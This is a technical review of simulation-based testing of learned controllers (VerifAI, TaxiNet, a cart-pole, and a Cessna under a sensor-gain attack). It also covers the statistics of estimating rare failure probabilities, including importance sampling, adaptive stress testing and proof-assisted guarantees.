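VerifAI records every failing run in an *error table*, with one row per failure and one column per feature. An engineer can plot the columns or have VerifAI look for clusters, the most common values and the directions in which the failures vary most. In one driving test, Dreossi and colleagues found a crash in which a neural network had detected an orange car instead of the traffic cones in front of it. The car's colour was a column in the table, so failures that shared a colour would have stood out.

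A table of failures alone can mislead. If 60 per cent of failures happened in the morning, the morning may be dangerous, or the sampler may have run most of its tests then. The tester needs the successful runs to tell which, but the example settings in VerifAI's guide don't save them.

In the 2019 paper, Dreossi and colleagues tested a neural network that they had trained to balance a pole on a cart. They trained it for 100,000 episodes with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. VerifAI then varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. A run failed if the pole tilted too far or the cart moved too far. According to VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies*, the limits were 12 degrees and 2.4 metres in training, and slightly looser in the test.

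The policy failed in 38 of 1,000 configurations. The paper describes the sampling as random in one place and as guided by the reward in another. If it was random, the failure rate over the chosen ranges is probably between 2.8 and 5.2 per cent. If the reward steered the search towards failures, the count can't be used to estimate that rate. Either way, the test shows that even without an attacker, a policy can look reliable after long training and still fail on poles and starting positions not far from the usual ones.

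### An aircraft that steers by camera

The closest precedent in aviation is a study by Fremont and colleagues at Berkeley, Santa Cruz and Boeing. It tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline using images from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. TaxiNet differs from the Georgia Tech controllers, which use a learned control law and receive their measurements as numbers.

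Boeing gave the Berkeley team the network without saying which images it had been trained on, so the team did not know where its training might have gaps. After drawing their first conclusions, the researchers learned the training details, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this second round.

The feature space covered the aircraft's starting position and heading, the time of day, the amount of rain and six types of cloud. The aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. It had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

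In over 4,000 random runs in X-Plane, TaxiNet met the specification only 55.2 per cent of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent. Since the runs were drawn at random, these percentages estimate how often TaxiNet fails under the distribution in the Scenic program. But that distribution makes 6 am as likely as noon, which is probably untrue of traffic at any real airport.

Plots of the recorded runs showed that TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed badly if the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway. Another runway crosses there, and the simulated images showed that the crossing hid the painted lines. Performance was much the same elsewhere along the runway, so a search could not use the robustness value to tell that it was getting close to the crossing. Only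 a sampler that spreads its tests out would find such a place reliably. The bad stretch is 7.5 per cent of the runway's tested length, so 40 random runs would miss it about 4 per cent of the time.

At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under dark cloud. Comparing images, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, and that clouds made the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they ran a clear day twice, with times from a Halton sequence. The erratic afternoon results disappeared in the second run, which had shadows switched off.

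To find which component was at fault, they also replayed the failures with the aircraft's true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the specification every time, so all the failures came from the network's errors, not from the steering controller alone. A tester could similarly replay each failure of an attacked flight controller with the attack removed, to see whether the policy would have failed anyway.

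### Retraining on what the search found

Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on images generated from the same Scenic program, without changing the number of images or the training settings.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on Halton-sampled scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
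| Retrained with extra scenes from the difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

The two versions trained on evenly varied scenes no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds, but the version trained on Halton-sampled scenes still failed at the crossing. For the last version, the researchers took 50 per cent of the training scenes from between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway, up from 20 per cent, and 35 per cent from the first 400 metres, also up from 20 per cent. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still typically strayed several metres from the line. On the rest of the runway, this version did worse than the other two.

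This is close to adversarial training because it makes the conditions that the controller handles badly more common in training, with a similar loss of performance elsewhere. Here, the adversary can choose only the time, place and weather, within the parameter ranges and before the run starts. The training therefore protects against situations an aircraft could plausibly meet, but perhaps does little against an attacker who reacts to what the aircraft does.

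However, most of TaxiNet's improvement, the step from 55 to 82 per cent, came from training on a wide variety of scenes, not from an adversary. The further drop in runway departures with Halton sampling may come from its more even coverage, but the study reports only one result for each version, so some of the difference could be chance variation in training.

VerifAI can automatically find conditions that cause failures, but training on them evidently isn't always better than adding more ordinary data. When cross-entropy sampling was applied to the network retrained on random scenes, it put about 79 per cent of its probability on starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres after some 1,200 runs. That network met the specification in 82 per cent of runs. Training it further with 20 per cent more images raised the figure to 85 per cent when the extra images were ordinary ones, left it at 82 per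 cent when they came from the conditions that cross-entropy sampling had picked out, and lowered it to 73 per cent when they were all of the crossing.

Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14 per cent failure rate clearly unacceptable for a safety-critical system and stress that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for service. The tests of the new versions also covered the same range of conditions as their training images, so the improvement may not carry over to snow, a different airport or anything else outside that range.

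### What VerifAI takes on trust

VerifAI cannot check whether the simulator is accurate. In the TaxiNet study, X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25 per cent, so the researchers excluded lower values. Otherwise, they would have recorded dry-weather tests as tests in light rain. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, warn that a failure found in simulation may come from the artificial sensor data. Their method searches labelled real recordings for moments that match a Scenic program, so that engineers can see whether the system also fails on real data. For TaxiNet, engineers would need real afternoon footage showing the aircraft's shadow.

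The choice of parameters also limits what a search can find. The search found the problem with the aircraft's shadow, which wasn't listed as a feature, because the time of day was a feature and X-Plane draws shadows. If every test had taken place at noon, TaxiNet would have looked much better. To test a controller under attack, the parameters have to include the attack. A search that varies the attack gain but never falsifies a sensor reading may find no failures in a policy that would crash the aircraft if a sensor were off by five degrees.

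The wording of the specification can also affect which runs count as failures. TaxiNet's ten-second allowance would let an aircraft swerve seven metres off the line in the first few seconds, come back and still pass. *ScenicRules* compared its rules with people's preferences between recorded drives. One rule requires the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. When the researchers checked only the car's centre point, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed, and its agreement with people fell from 81 to 79 per cent.

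A strict specification can also make a failure rate sound worse than it is. *ScenicRules* used VerifAI's bandit sampler to test a PPO-trained driving policy and a conventional rule-based planner. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, the learned policy broke at least one rule in 96.9 per cent of runs and the planner in 76.6 per cent. But the rules cover lane centring and passenger comfort as well as collisions, so a jerky stop counts as a failure. The paper also reports an average error value, which gives more weight to serious violations. In scenes based on real near-accidents and collisions, again without pedestrians or cyclists, this was 0.25 for the learned policy and 0.47 for the planner.

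### Present state

That study, from February 2026, shows that researchers still use VerifAI to test learned controllers. But according to the toolkit's tutorial, its two original reinforcement-learning demonstrations, including the cart-pole, can't easily be run at the moment because they depend on a software library that doesn't work with newer versions of TensorFlow. Anyone who wanted to repeat the 38-in-1,000 result would first have to port the example to a current library.

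Newer work from the same research groups does more than search for failures. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines tests with proofs to obtain a probabilistic guarantee. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) adds to VerifAI a prototype that estimates how likely a neural driving controller is to meet its specification.

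## The cart-pole and Cessna 172 tests

Seo used VerifAI for two kinds of test in 2022. An *algorithm test* trains a new controller under a given attack gain λ and checks how well it works. A *model test* keeps one trained controller and varies the plant or the weather. The attack appears only in the algorithm tests, where the weather doesn't vary, so the tests don't measure how controllers trained under different attacks perform in different weather.

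### The test loop

VerifAI starts each test by drawing a value for every parameter the test varies. In an algorithm test, the program records an exploratory run with the attack active, computes a policy from the recording and runs that policy without the attack. In a model test, the program uses the saved weights of an earlier policy. It then computes a score from the states the simulator returns, and VerifAI adds the conditions to its error table if the score is too high.

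Seo calls this falsification, but in the weather tests VerifAI only drew every parameter from a uniform distribution and recorded the results, without steering the sampling towards failures.

The *penalty score* adds up the distance from the target state over the last $T$ seconds of a run:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=T_f-T}^{T_f} \lVert c - x_t \rVert$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $c$ is the target and $T_f$ is the end of the run. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the state and the target. If the cart is 0.3 metres from its target position, the pole leans by 0.4 radians and nothing is moving, the distance is 0.5.

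The score gives a metre and a radian equal weight, but the learner's cost function for the cart-pole weights the squared pole angle 100 times as heavily as the squared cart position. A six-degree lean adds about as much to the cost function as a cart one metre from its target. A controller can therefore do well on its cost function and still get a bad score. The cart-pole simulation saved the state every 0.01 seconds, and a run failed if it scored more than 30 over the last five seconds. If every saved reading counts, a cart that balances its pole perfectly but stays seven centimetres from its target scores 35 and fails.

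Another weakness, Seo points out, is that the score may penalise movement towards the target more than rest in the wrong place. A pole hanging still is at a distance of 3.1 from the target, but one passing the horizontal just fast enough to reach the top is at a distance of 5.6, because its rotation rate also counts as an error.

Seo suggests fixing this by scoring runs with the learner's own cost function. That would make the weights match, but a cost is a sum and could still hide a short, dangerous moment, as in the runway example. Neither of Seo's experiments used a temporal-logic specification, which would have caught such a moment.

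### The cart-pole results

The pole starts hanging straight down, and the controller has to swing it up and keep it upright by pushing only the cart. Seo chose this task as the simple case and simulated it in OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement-learning problems.

Each algorithm test recorded 500 seconds of exploratory motion, split into 100 five-second blocks according to the parameter file. When switching was on, the program picked one of the four states at random in each block and raised its gain from 1 to 5. Any run in which the cart travelled more than 200 metres received a large fixed penalty.

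Seo ran 500 algorithm tests and sorted them by λ into seven bins. Controllers trained with negative λ failed more often than those trained with positive λ. Switching made the learner marginally better at positive λ and brought no significant improvement at negative λ. (A bin holds about 71 tests, or half that if the 500 include both the runs with switching and those without, which Seo leaves unclear.)

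For the model tests, Seo took the controller with the lowest score and ran it 1,000 times on slightly different plants.

| Parameter | Range | Correlation with penalty score |
|---|---|---|
| Pole length | 0.9 to 1.1 m | 0.204 |
| Cart mass | 0.9 to 1.1 kg | 0.194 |
| Pole mass | 0.09 to 0.11 kg | 0.142 |
| Cart's starting position | -1 to +1 m | 0.104 |

A correlation of 1 means that the score rises in a perfect straight line with the parameter, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. If VerifAI drew the four parameters independently, straight-line relationships account for only 11 per cent of the variation in the score, which is the sum of the squared correlations. Nothing else seems to have varied between runs, so most of the variation must come from effects that a correlation can't measure.

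Correlation with the score can hide the effect of the starting position. Suppose the controller failed whenever the cart started more than 0.8 metres from the centre, on either side. The position would then determine every failure, but its correlation with the score would be close to zero because the failures on the left would cancel those on the right. Correlating the score with the distance from the centre would reveal the problem. The fixed penalty for runaway carts also distorts the figures, since a handful of these runs can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Seo's conclusion that pole length matters most and starting position least is therefore weakly supported.

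### The Cessna under attack

In the aircraft task, the plane starts 1,200 metres above the ground at 50 metres a second, and the controller has to bring its pitch and roll to zero. X-Plane calculates the aerodynamic forces on the wings, fuselage and tail separately, so its simulation is much more demanding than the cart-pole.

Each algorithm test recorded 1,200 seconds of exploratory flight and then flew the new controller for 20 seconds. When switching was on, the program once a minute picked a state to emphasise. Seo ran 100 tests with switching and 100 without. At normal speed, X-Plane would need about 34 hours for each set, which probably explains why the Cessna was tested so many fewer times than the cart-pole.

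The score covers the whole 20-second flight, including the time the aircraft takes to level out. If a flight begins at a 30-degree bank and the controller halves the bank every 1.4 seconds, the bank alone adds about 10 points. A low score may therefore partly reflect an easy start.

Sometimes the learning algorithm did not converge, and Seo gave those runs the highest score, 185. The table converts the main scores into an average distance from level flight. It assumes 200 readings per flight and a state in radians, which Seo doesn't specify. (In degrees, the best score would mean an average error of a fiftieth of a degree, which is hardly believable.)

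| Result | Penalty score | Average distance, as an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Controller chosen for the weather tests, in its own test | 3.97 | 1.1° |
| Average in the weather tests, at most rain settings | about 15 to 20 | 4.3° to 5.7° |
| A run that approached level flight but never settled | 21.04 | 6.0° |
| Learning did not converge | 185 | 53° |

Seo plotted the average score in nine bins of λ. At positive λ, switching clearly improved on the failures that occurred without it, but at negative λ it brought no significant improvement. The thesis includes no statistical test of either result.

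With nine bins, each average rests on about 11 runs. If ten of them score 10 and one does not converge, the average rises from 10 to 26. If one run in ten failed to converge regardless of λ or switching, two bins would contain different numbers of failures about 70 per cent of the time, and their averages would then typically differ by 16 points or more by chance. An improvement across all four positive bins, which hold about 44 runs in each set, would be much harder to explain by chance. Judging whether chance explains it would require the number of non-converging runs with and without switching, but Seo reports only the averages.

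The average also combines the share of recordings that yield a controller with the quality of those controllers. Seo mentions failures without switching, which suggests that the Cessna's improvement came largely from a higher convergence rate. An operator would notice that a fit had not converged before anyone flew the controller. A controller that converges but flies badly is much more dangerous, and the average alone cannot show whether switching made such controllers rarer.

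### The Cessna in bad weather

For the model tests, Seo took the controller that had scored 3.97 and flew it 500 times in varying weather.

| Parameter | Range | Correlation with penalty score |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulence | 0 to 6 | 0.924 |
| Cloud level | 0 to 5 | 0.552 |
| Rain probability | 0 to 1 | 0.065 |

The average score rose almost linearly with turbulence. Across rain probabilities, it stayed between roughly 15 and 20, which is four to five times the controller's score in its own test and not far below the 21.04 of the run that never settled. If the line starts at 3.97 in still air and reaches 17.5 at the middle turbulence level, the average at the strongest turbulence is about 31.

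Some of this increase must be unavoidable, because turbulence shakes any aircraft. Seo did not test a conventional autopilot, or a Cessna with its controls centred, in the same weather, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 17.5 is due to the controller. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* includes this kind of comparison for spin recovery, with the learned controller alone, the conventional one alone and the two combined.

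Another reason for the gap is that Seo chose the controller for its good score, and the best result from a large set of tests is usually partly due to luck, such as a starting attitude close to level. Flying the controller again several times in the original conditions would have shown how much of the 3.97 was repeatable.

Good tracking in one flight is also weak evidence that the learned weights are right. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) shows that a standard adaptive controller's tracking error can shrink to zero while its weights stay wrong, unless the motion is varied enough to correct them. Wrong weights may do no harm until the aircraft meets conditions outside its training data.

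If cloud and turbulence varied independently, the squares of their correlations with the score could not add up to more than 1, apart from a small sampling error, but they add up to 1.16. For both correlations with the score to be right, the correlation between cloud and turbulence must be at least 0.19, more than four times the typical chance correlation in 500 independent draws. Either the weather settings were linked in some way, or Seo calculated the correlations from averages over groups of flights. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual flights and can turn a modest correlation into a very high one.

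Seo notes that X-Plane produces rain only at cloud level 4 or above and that this probably affected the correlation for cloud. It must also have weakened the correlation for rain. If the cloud level is uniform between 0 and 5, the rain setting has no effect in four flights out of five, which cuts its overall correlation to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Analysing only the flights at cloud level 4 or above would give a fairer figure. The firmest finding from these 500 flights is that turbulence worsens the score, which Seo calls obvious.

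### Why switching may have helped

The attack doesn't depend on which gain is high, so the unpredictability of the switching can't explain the improvement at positive λ, although Seo presents it as the reason the defence works.

Changing the gains may give the learner better training data, because it helps separate the effect of the input from the plant's own motion. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) considers the plant $x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + b u_t$ under the feedback $u_t = -k x_t$, with one value of $k$ for part of the recording and another for the rest. It proves that the data determine unique values of $\alpha$ and $b$ if and only if the two gains differ.

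Noise also distorts the estimate of $b$ more when the two gains are close together. Each step multiplies the state by $\alpha - bk$, where $k$ is the gain. If noise raises the measured factor by 0.01 for one gain and lowers it by 0.01 for the other, the error in $b$ is 0.07 with gains of 0.5 and 0.8, but 0.4 with gains of 0.5 and 0.55. Seo's cart-pole gains of 1 and 5 are far apart, which should make the fit less sensitive to noise.

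Control engineers have known about this benefit for half a century. Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström (1974), in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control*, showed that switching between feedback laws can make closed-loop data as informative about a linear plant as data recorded without feedback. The number of laws needed depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. Battistelli and Tesi (2015), in *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems*, proved that almost any choice of $2M+1$ controllers is enough to make the parameters of a linear plant with $M$ unknown parameters identifiable. Their guarantee holds for every switching sequence that uses each controller for some time, however predictable the sequence is.

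Seo's recordings contained exploration noise, so switching could only improve data that were already informative. But noise is often not enough. Wallace and Si describe conditioning problems that were often bad enough to make the weights diverge, and adding a few basis functions could make them worse by several orders of magnitude. Seo's learner fits 74 weights for the Cessna, so the runs that scored 185 may well have had this problem, with or without an attack.

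Wallace and Si also describe a conflict between good control and good data, because a controller that suppresses disturbances well also suppresses the noise meant to excite the plant. Seo's switching partly avoids this because the raised gain multiplies the exploration noise as well as the feedback. But the switching also makes the commands stronger. On the cart-pole, the average gain across the four states is 2 with switching and 1 without, so the improvement might come entirely from the stronger commands and not from changing the gains.

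The results only partly fit this explanation. The input has 2.25 times as much energy under an attack with λ = 0.2 as under one with λ = -0.2, which may be why negative λ caused more failures on the cart-pole. But better excitation should help most where the data are poorest, which would be at negative λ, and switching helped least there.

X-Plane's limits on the controls could explain that pattern. The simulator caps commands at full deflection, so an attack with λ = 0.2 enlarges a command of 0.50 by the full 20 per cent but one of 0.93 by only 8 per cent. With λ = -0.2, the attack reduces both by 20 per cent. Because switching produces more large commands, it would weaken the attack when λ is positive and leave it unchanged when λ is negative. Seo doesn't report how often the commands reached the limit, so this explanation is a guess.

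The two learners compared may also differ in pruning. Seo's algorithm combines switching with pruning of weight updates, and it is unclear whether the learner without switching pruned its updates too. Pruning directly affects convergence. The Cessna's parameter file allows at most 200 iterations, so a learner that changes only a few weights at a time could run out before it converges.

### What later work took up

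Seo and colleagues presented the Cessna work in 2023, and Vamvoudakis and Jiang listed it among their project's results in 2024. No later paper appears to have repeated or extended the tests. Seo proposed retraining controllers on the conditions in which they fail. Seo also proposed moving on to harder problems, such as networks of several vehicles, because the thesis had covered only what Seo called trivial topics, like attitude control.

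Researchers from the same group have since turned to deception as a more deliberate form of defence. Fotiadis and colleagues (2025) point out that a moving-target defence changes the system without controlling what the attacker learns. Their method does control this, but the defender has to know the plant's equations.

*Adaptive Mitigation of Insider Threats via Off-Policy Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares a grant with the Georgia Tech project, studies an adversary who cooperates in a shared task at first and later turns selfish or hostile, at times the controller does not know. The controller learns again from new data at regular intervals. Seo's learner computes its policy once, from a single recording, so it cannot respond if the attack changes afterwards. Xu and colleagues' convergence proof covers linear plants and requires the adversary to keep each behaviour for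 a minimum time.

### An experiment that would isolate the defence

To find out what the switching contributes, an experimenter could train controllers from five kinds of recording.

| Recording | Gains during data collection | What a comparison with random switching would show |
|---|---|---|
| No switching | All at 1 | Whether the improvement is repeatable |
| Constant higher gain | All at the average of the switched gains | Whether stronger commands are enough |
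| Public timetable | One raised at a time, in a fixed order, for equal periods | Whether unpredictability matters |
| Extra noise | All at 1, with more exploration noise | Whether any richer data would do |
| Random switching | One raised at a time, at random | (Seo's method) |

The pruning rule, the length of the recordings and the starting attitudes would have to be the same in every run. The experimenter would also report fits that don't converge separately from the scores of the controllers that fly. With 20 recordings of each kind at five values of λ, including zero, the Cessna would need 500 runs, or about seven days of simulation at normal speed. The runs at λ = 0 are essential because a method that helps just as much without an attack is improving the learning in general, not defending it.

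The public timetable would probably work as well as random switching against Seo's attack. A fair test of unpredictability needs an attacker who can exploit a known timetable, for example by scaling the commands only while the roll gain is high. The attack should also be stronger. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* describes an attacker who corrupts the data to destabilise any controller the victim might compute from it, without knowing the victim's design method.

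Randomness can help against poisoned data even when it doesn't hide anything. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026), the controller adds a small random signal to its input while it operates. Once the new data are varied enough, the controller can, under certain conditions, recover the original values of the older, corrupted data. The extra-noise recordings would show whether plain noise protects Seo's learner as well as switching does, but they would not test this recovery method.

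A sixth kind of recording could contain the measured positions of the control surfaces instead of the commands, which would stop Seo's attack from corrupting the data. If controllers trained on these recordings did as well as those trained with switching, a few position sensors would be the simpler defence, at least against an attacker who couldn't falsify their readings.

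## How much confidence simulated runs can give

A flight controller that passes every simulated test may have no faults, or it may fail so rarely that the tests missed it. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. At 95 per cent confidence, a tester rules out every $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The highest failure probability that remains is

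$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly -3.

| Clean runs | Failure probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Each average in Seo's Cessna results comes from about 11 runs. Even if all 11 had gone well, the training method could still fail in almost one attempt in four.

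Similar reasoning applies when some runs fail. The cart-pole of Dreossi and colleagues failed 38 of 1,000 tests, which gives the earlier estimate of 2.8 to 5.2 per cent for its true failure rate. At 2.8 per cent, 1,000 tests would produce 28 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 38 is about two standard deviations above the average. At 5.2 per cent, they would produce 52 on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so 38 is two standard deviations below. The range holds only if VerifAI drew the configurations independently, without steering towards failures.

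Independence can fail in less obvious ways. The formula doesn't strictly apply to a Halton sequence, for example, because each point depends on the ones before it. Repeated flights of the same controller also share its weights. Suppose one training run in five yields a bad controller. A tester who trains ten controllers and flies each 100 times has an 11 per cent chance of getting ten good ones, in which case the 1,000 flights would not reveal the problem. The sample size for a claim about the training method is the number of controllers, which is ten. Seo's 500 flights in bad weather all used one controller, so they are evidence about that controller only.

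### A billion flight hours

Makers of large aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure condition that would normally destroy the aircraft should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That allowed one catastrophic system failure in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion. The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA says that it is not a goal for the accident rate. (Small aircraft such as the Cessna 172 come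 under other guidance, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), which has separate probability standards for four classes of aircraft.)

An engineer would need about 3 billion hours of flight without a failure to show by testing alone, at 95 per cent confidence, that a controller fails no more than once per billion hours. If each of Seo's 20-second tests stands for 20 seconds of ordinary flight, that is 540 billion tests, which would take one simulator running at normal speed some 340,000 years. By the same conversion, 1,000 tests without a failure amount to 5.6 hours of flight, which is too little to rule out an average of one failure every two hours.

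Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The wait is 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The calculation treats the software as a black box, so it applies equally to a learned policy.

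Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the record of one experimental program and estimated that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. Finding the last of the 23 faults would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a policy on its failures probably has the same difficulty, and each retraining could also introduce new faults.

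Random simulation can still measure moderately rare events. Researchers tested ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, in 75 million simulated encounters. Near-collisions occurred in 0.036 per cent of them, compared with 0.044 per cent for the older system it replaces. With so many runs, that difference is far too large to be due to chance. However, few developers of a learned controller could run that many detailed simulations.

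### Steering towards failures and correcting for it

A sampler that favours conditions where failure is likely finds failures sooner, but the share of its runs that fail depends on how strongly it favours those conditions. Suppose a controller fails in 1 per cent of conditions, all of them strong crosswinds. About 10 of 1,000 random runs would fail. If a sampler had learned to run half its simulations in those crosswinds, about 500 of 1,000 would fail with the same controller.

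*Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let $d(x)$ be the probability of meeting conditions $x$ in service and $q(x)$ the probability that the sampler picks them. The estimated failure probability after $N$ runs is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failing runs } i} \frac{d(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

In the example the weight is 0.01/0.5, so each of the 500 failures counts as a fiftieth of a failure, and the estimate is again 1 per cent. Random sampling would need about 100 times as many runs to give an equally precise estimate.

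The ideal sampler would pick only failing conditions, in proportion to how often they occur in service. As Corso and colleagues point out, nobody can build it, because that requires knowing the failure probability that the test is supposed to estimate. Practical methods approximate it from failures already found, so they need many failures to work from.

The correction works badly for a kind of failure that the sampler rarely picks. Suppose the same controller also fails in a certain type of icing, which accounts for 0.5 per cent of conditions, but the sampler picks it only once in 10,000 runs. Nine times out of ten, a test of 1,000 runs includes no icing and the estimate stays near 1 per cent, although the true figure is 1.5 per cent. In the other tests, a single icing failure counts as 50 and raises the estimate to about 6 per cent. The estimates average 1.5 per cent, but no single test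 gives a figure close to that. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that a good estimate often requires a sampler that covers several kinds of failure, whereas a learner that only maximises its reward can concentrate on one.

VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler draws from explicit bucket probabilities, so a tester who logged them at every draw could reweight the results. The bandit sampler always takes the bucket with the highest score. Given the earlier results, every other bucket has a probability of zero, which makes reweighting impossible.

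The weights vary widely on long flights, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. If a gust has a 10 per cent chance of occurring at each of 200 steps and the sampler doubles this to 20 per cent, most runs have between 30 and 50 gusts. A run with 30 has about 3,300 times the weight of a run with 40, so a few runs can determine the estimate. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the sampler's probabilities depend on the current state, so that it can, for example, add gusts mainly when the aircraft is already banked steeply. On four test systems, the method gave more accurate estimates than random sampling and earlier kinds of importance sampling.

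*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) reduces the number of simulations in another way. It fits a statistical model to a small set of simulated runs and applies importance sampling to that model, which takes little compute to evaluate. The estimate is only as accurate as the model's boundary between passing and failing. For instance, if none of the runs had started near TaxiNet's runway crossing, the model would probably have predicted no failures there.

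All these methods also assume that $d(x)$ is correct. If strong crosswinds make up 3 per cent of conditions instead of 1 per cent, the estimate is a third of the true value, and more simulation won't correct it.

### The most likely way to fail

Engineers often want to know how a system is most likely to fail, even if they can't reliably estimate how often it will. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A learning program chooses the disturbance at each step and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so three gusts with a probability of 0.1 each score better than one gust with a probability of 0.0001. At the end of the run, the program receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty that grows with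 how far the system was from failing.

The researchers applied this to prototypes of ACAS X. The program chose how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The 18 per cent measures how often the search succeeded and can't be used to estimate how often ACAS X fails. In the other 82 encounters, either no near-collision was possible or the search missed one.

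Searches with three aircraft found cases where all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way, a known flaw that the developers were already addressing. Many other failures required very odd flying, such as a pilot briefly manoeuvring against the instruction before obeying it. The ranking of failures by likelihood also depends on the pilot model. Lee and colleagues say sudden aggressive manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because the model leaves out the early traffic alerts pilots receive.

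A variant of the method runs two systems side by side with the same random numbers and looks for disturbances that make only one of them fail. It found 28 near-collisions when ACAS X was the system under test and 39 when the older system was. The same search could compare a controller trained with Seo's switching to one trained without it, and find gusts or starting attitudes that make only one of them fail.

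### Combining tests with proofs

ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues, gets its probabilities from ordinary random runs but reduces the range of conditions that need testing. The user divides the system into components and writes a *contract* for each, stating what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. A contract can rest on a machine-checked proof, an outside assumption or a set of simulations. For simulations, the tool calculates a lower bound on the probability of success. When no run fails, this bound matches the formula at the start of this section. The tool fixes the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good would overstate the confidence.

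In one case study, a simulated drone flew along a wall in wind. It had to keep a minimum distance from the wall and the ground, and to move closer whenever it was too far away. In 53 per cent of the scenes, the wind was light enough and satellite reception good enough for the assumed sensor and control limits to apply. Proofs covered those scenes, so all the simulations could be run on the other 47 per cent. Eight hours of simulation showed, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the drone would succeed in at least 99.81 per cent of all scenes. Testing the drone as a whole for the same time gave 99.61 per cent. Using the proofs therefore cut the upper bound on the failure rate by about half, as expected when only 47 per cent of the scenes need testing.

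Vin and colleagues also tested an automatic emergency brake. Eight hours of simulation gave a guarantee of 94.59 per cent with the conditions divided into tested and proved, and 91.55 per cent without that division. Both figures include an assumed 1 per cent chance that the brakes don't slow the car as specified, so more simulation could not have raised either above 99 per cent. Writing the brake's proofs by hand took a long time, but the programming agent Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

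The drone's guarantee assumes that its sensors are as accurate as the contracts specify, that it follows commands within set limits and that the pieces of evidence are independent. The guarantee covers only the simulated drone, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. An attacker could exploit the assumption about the sensors, because a forged satellite signal would break the sensor contract even in good conditions, which nobody simulated.

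### Estimating long scenarios from short ones

Statistical model checking uses random simulation runs to estimate, with a stated confidence, the probability that a specification holds. It normally needs new simulations for every scenario. The prototype that Pomalapally and colleagues built into VerifAI in 2026 simulates short pieces of a drive (a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve) once, then combines them to estimate results for longer drives.

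A car that has just driven down a straight road may enter an intersection faster than one that starts there. The program therefore reweights the intersection runs by importance sampling, giving more weight to runs whose starting state is common at the end of the straight road. It also keeps track of the specification from piece to piece. For example, one rule allows only one near-stop, so a car that nearly stopped on the straight road must not do so again at the intersection.

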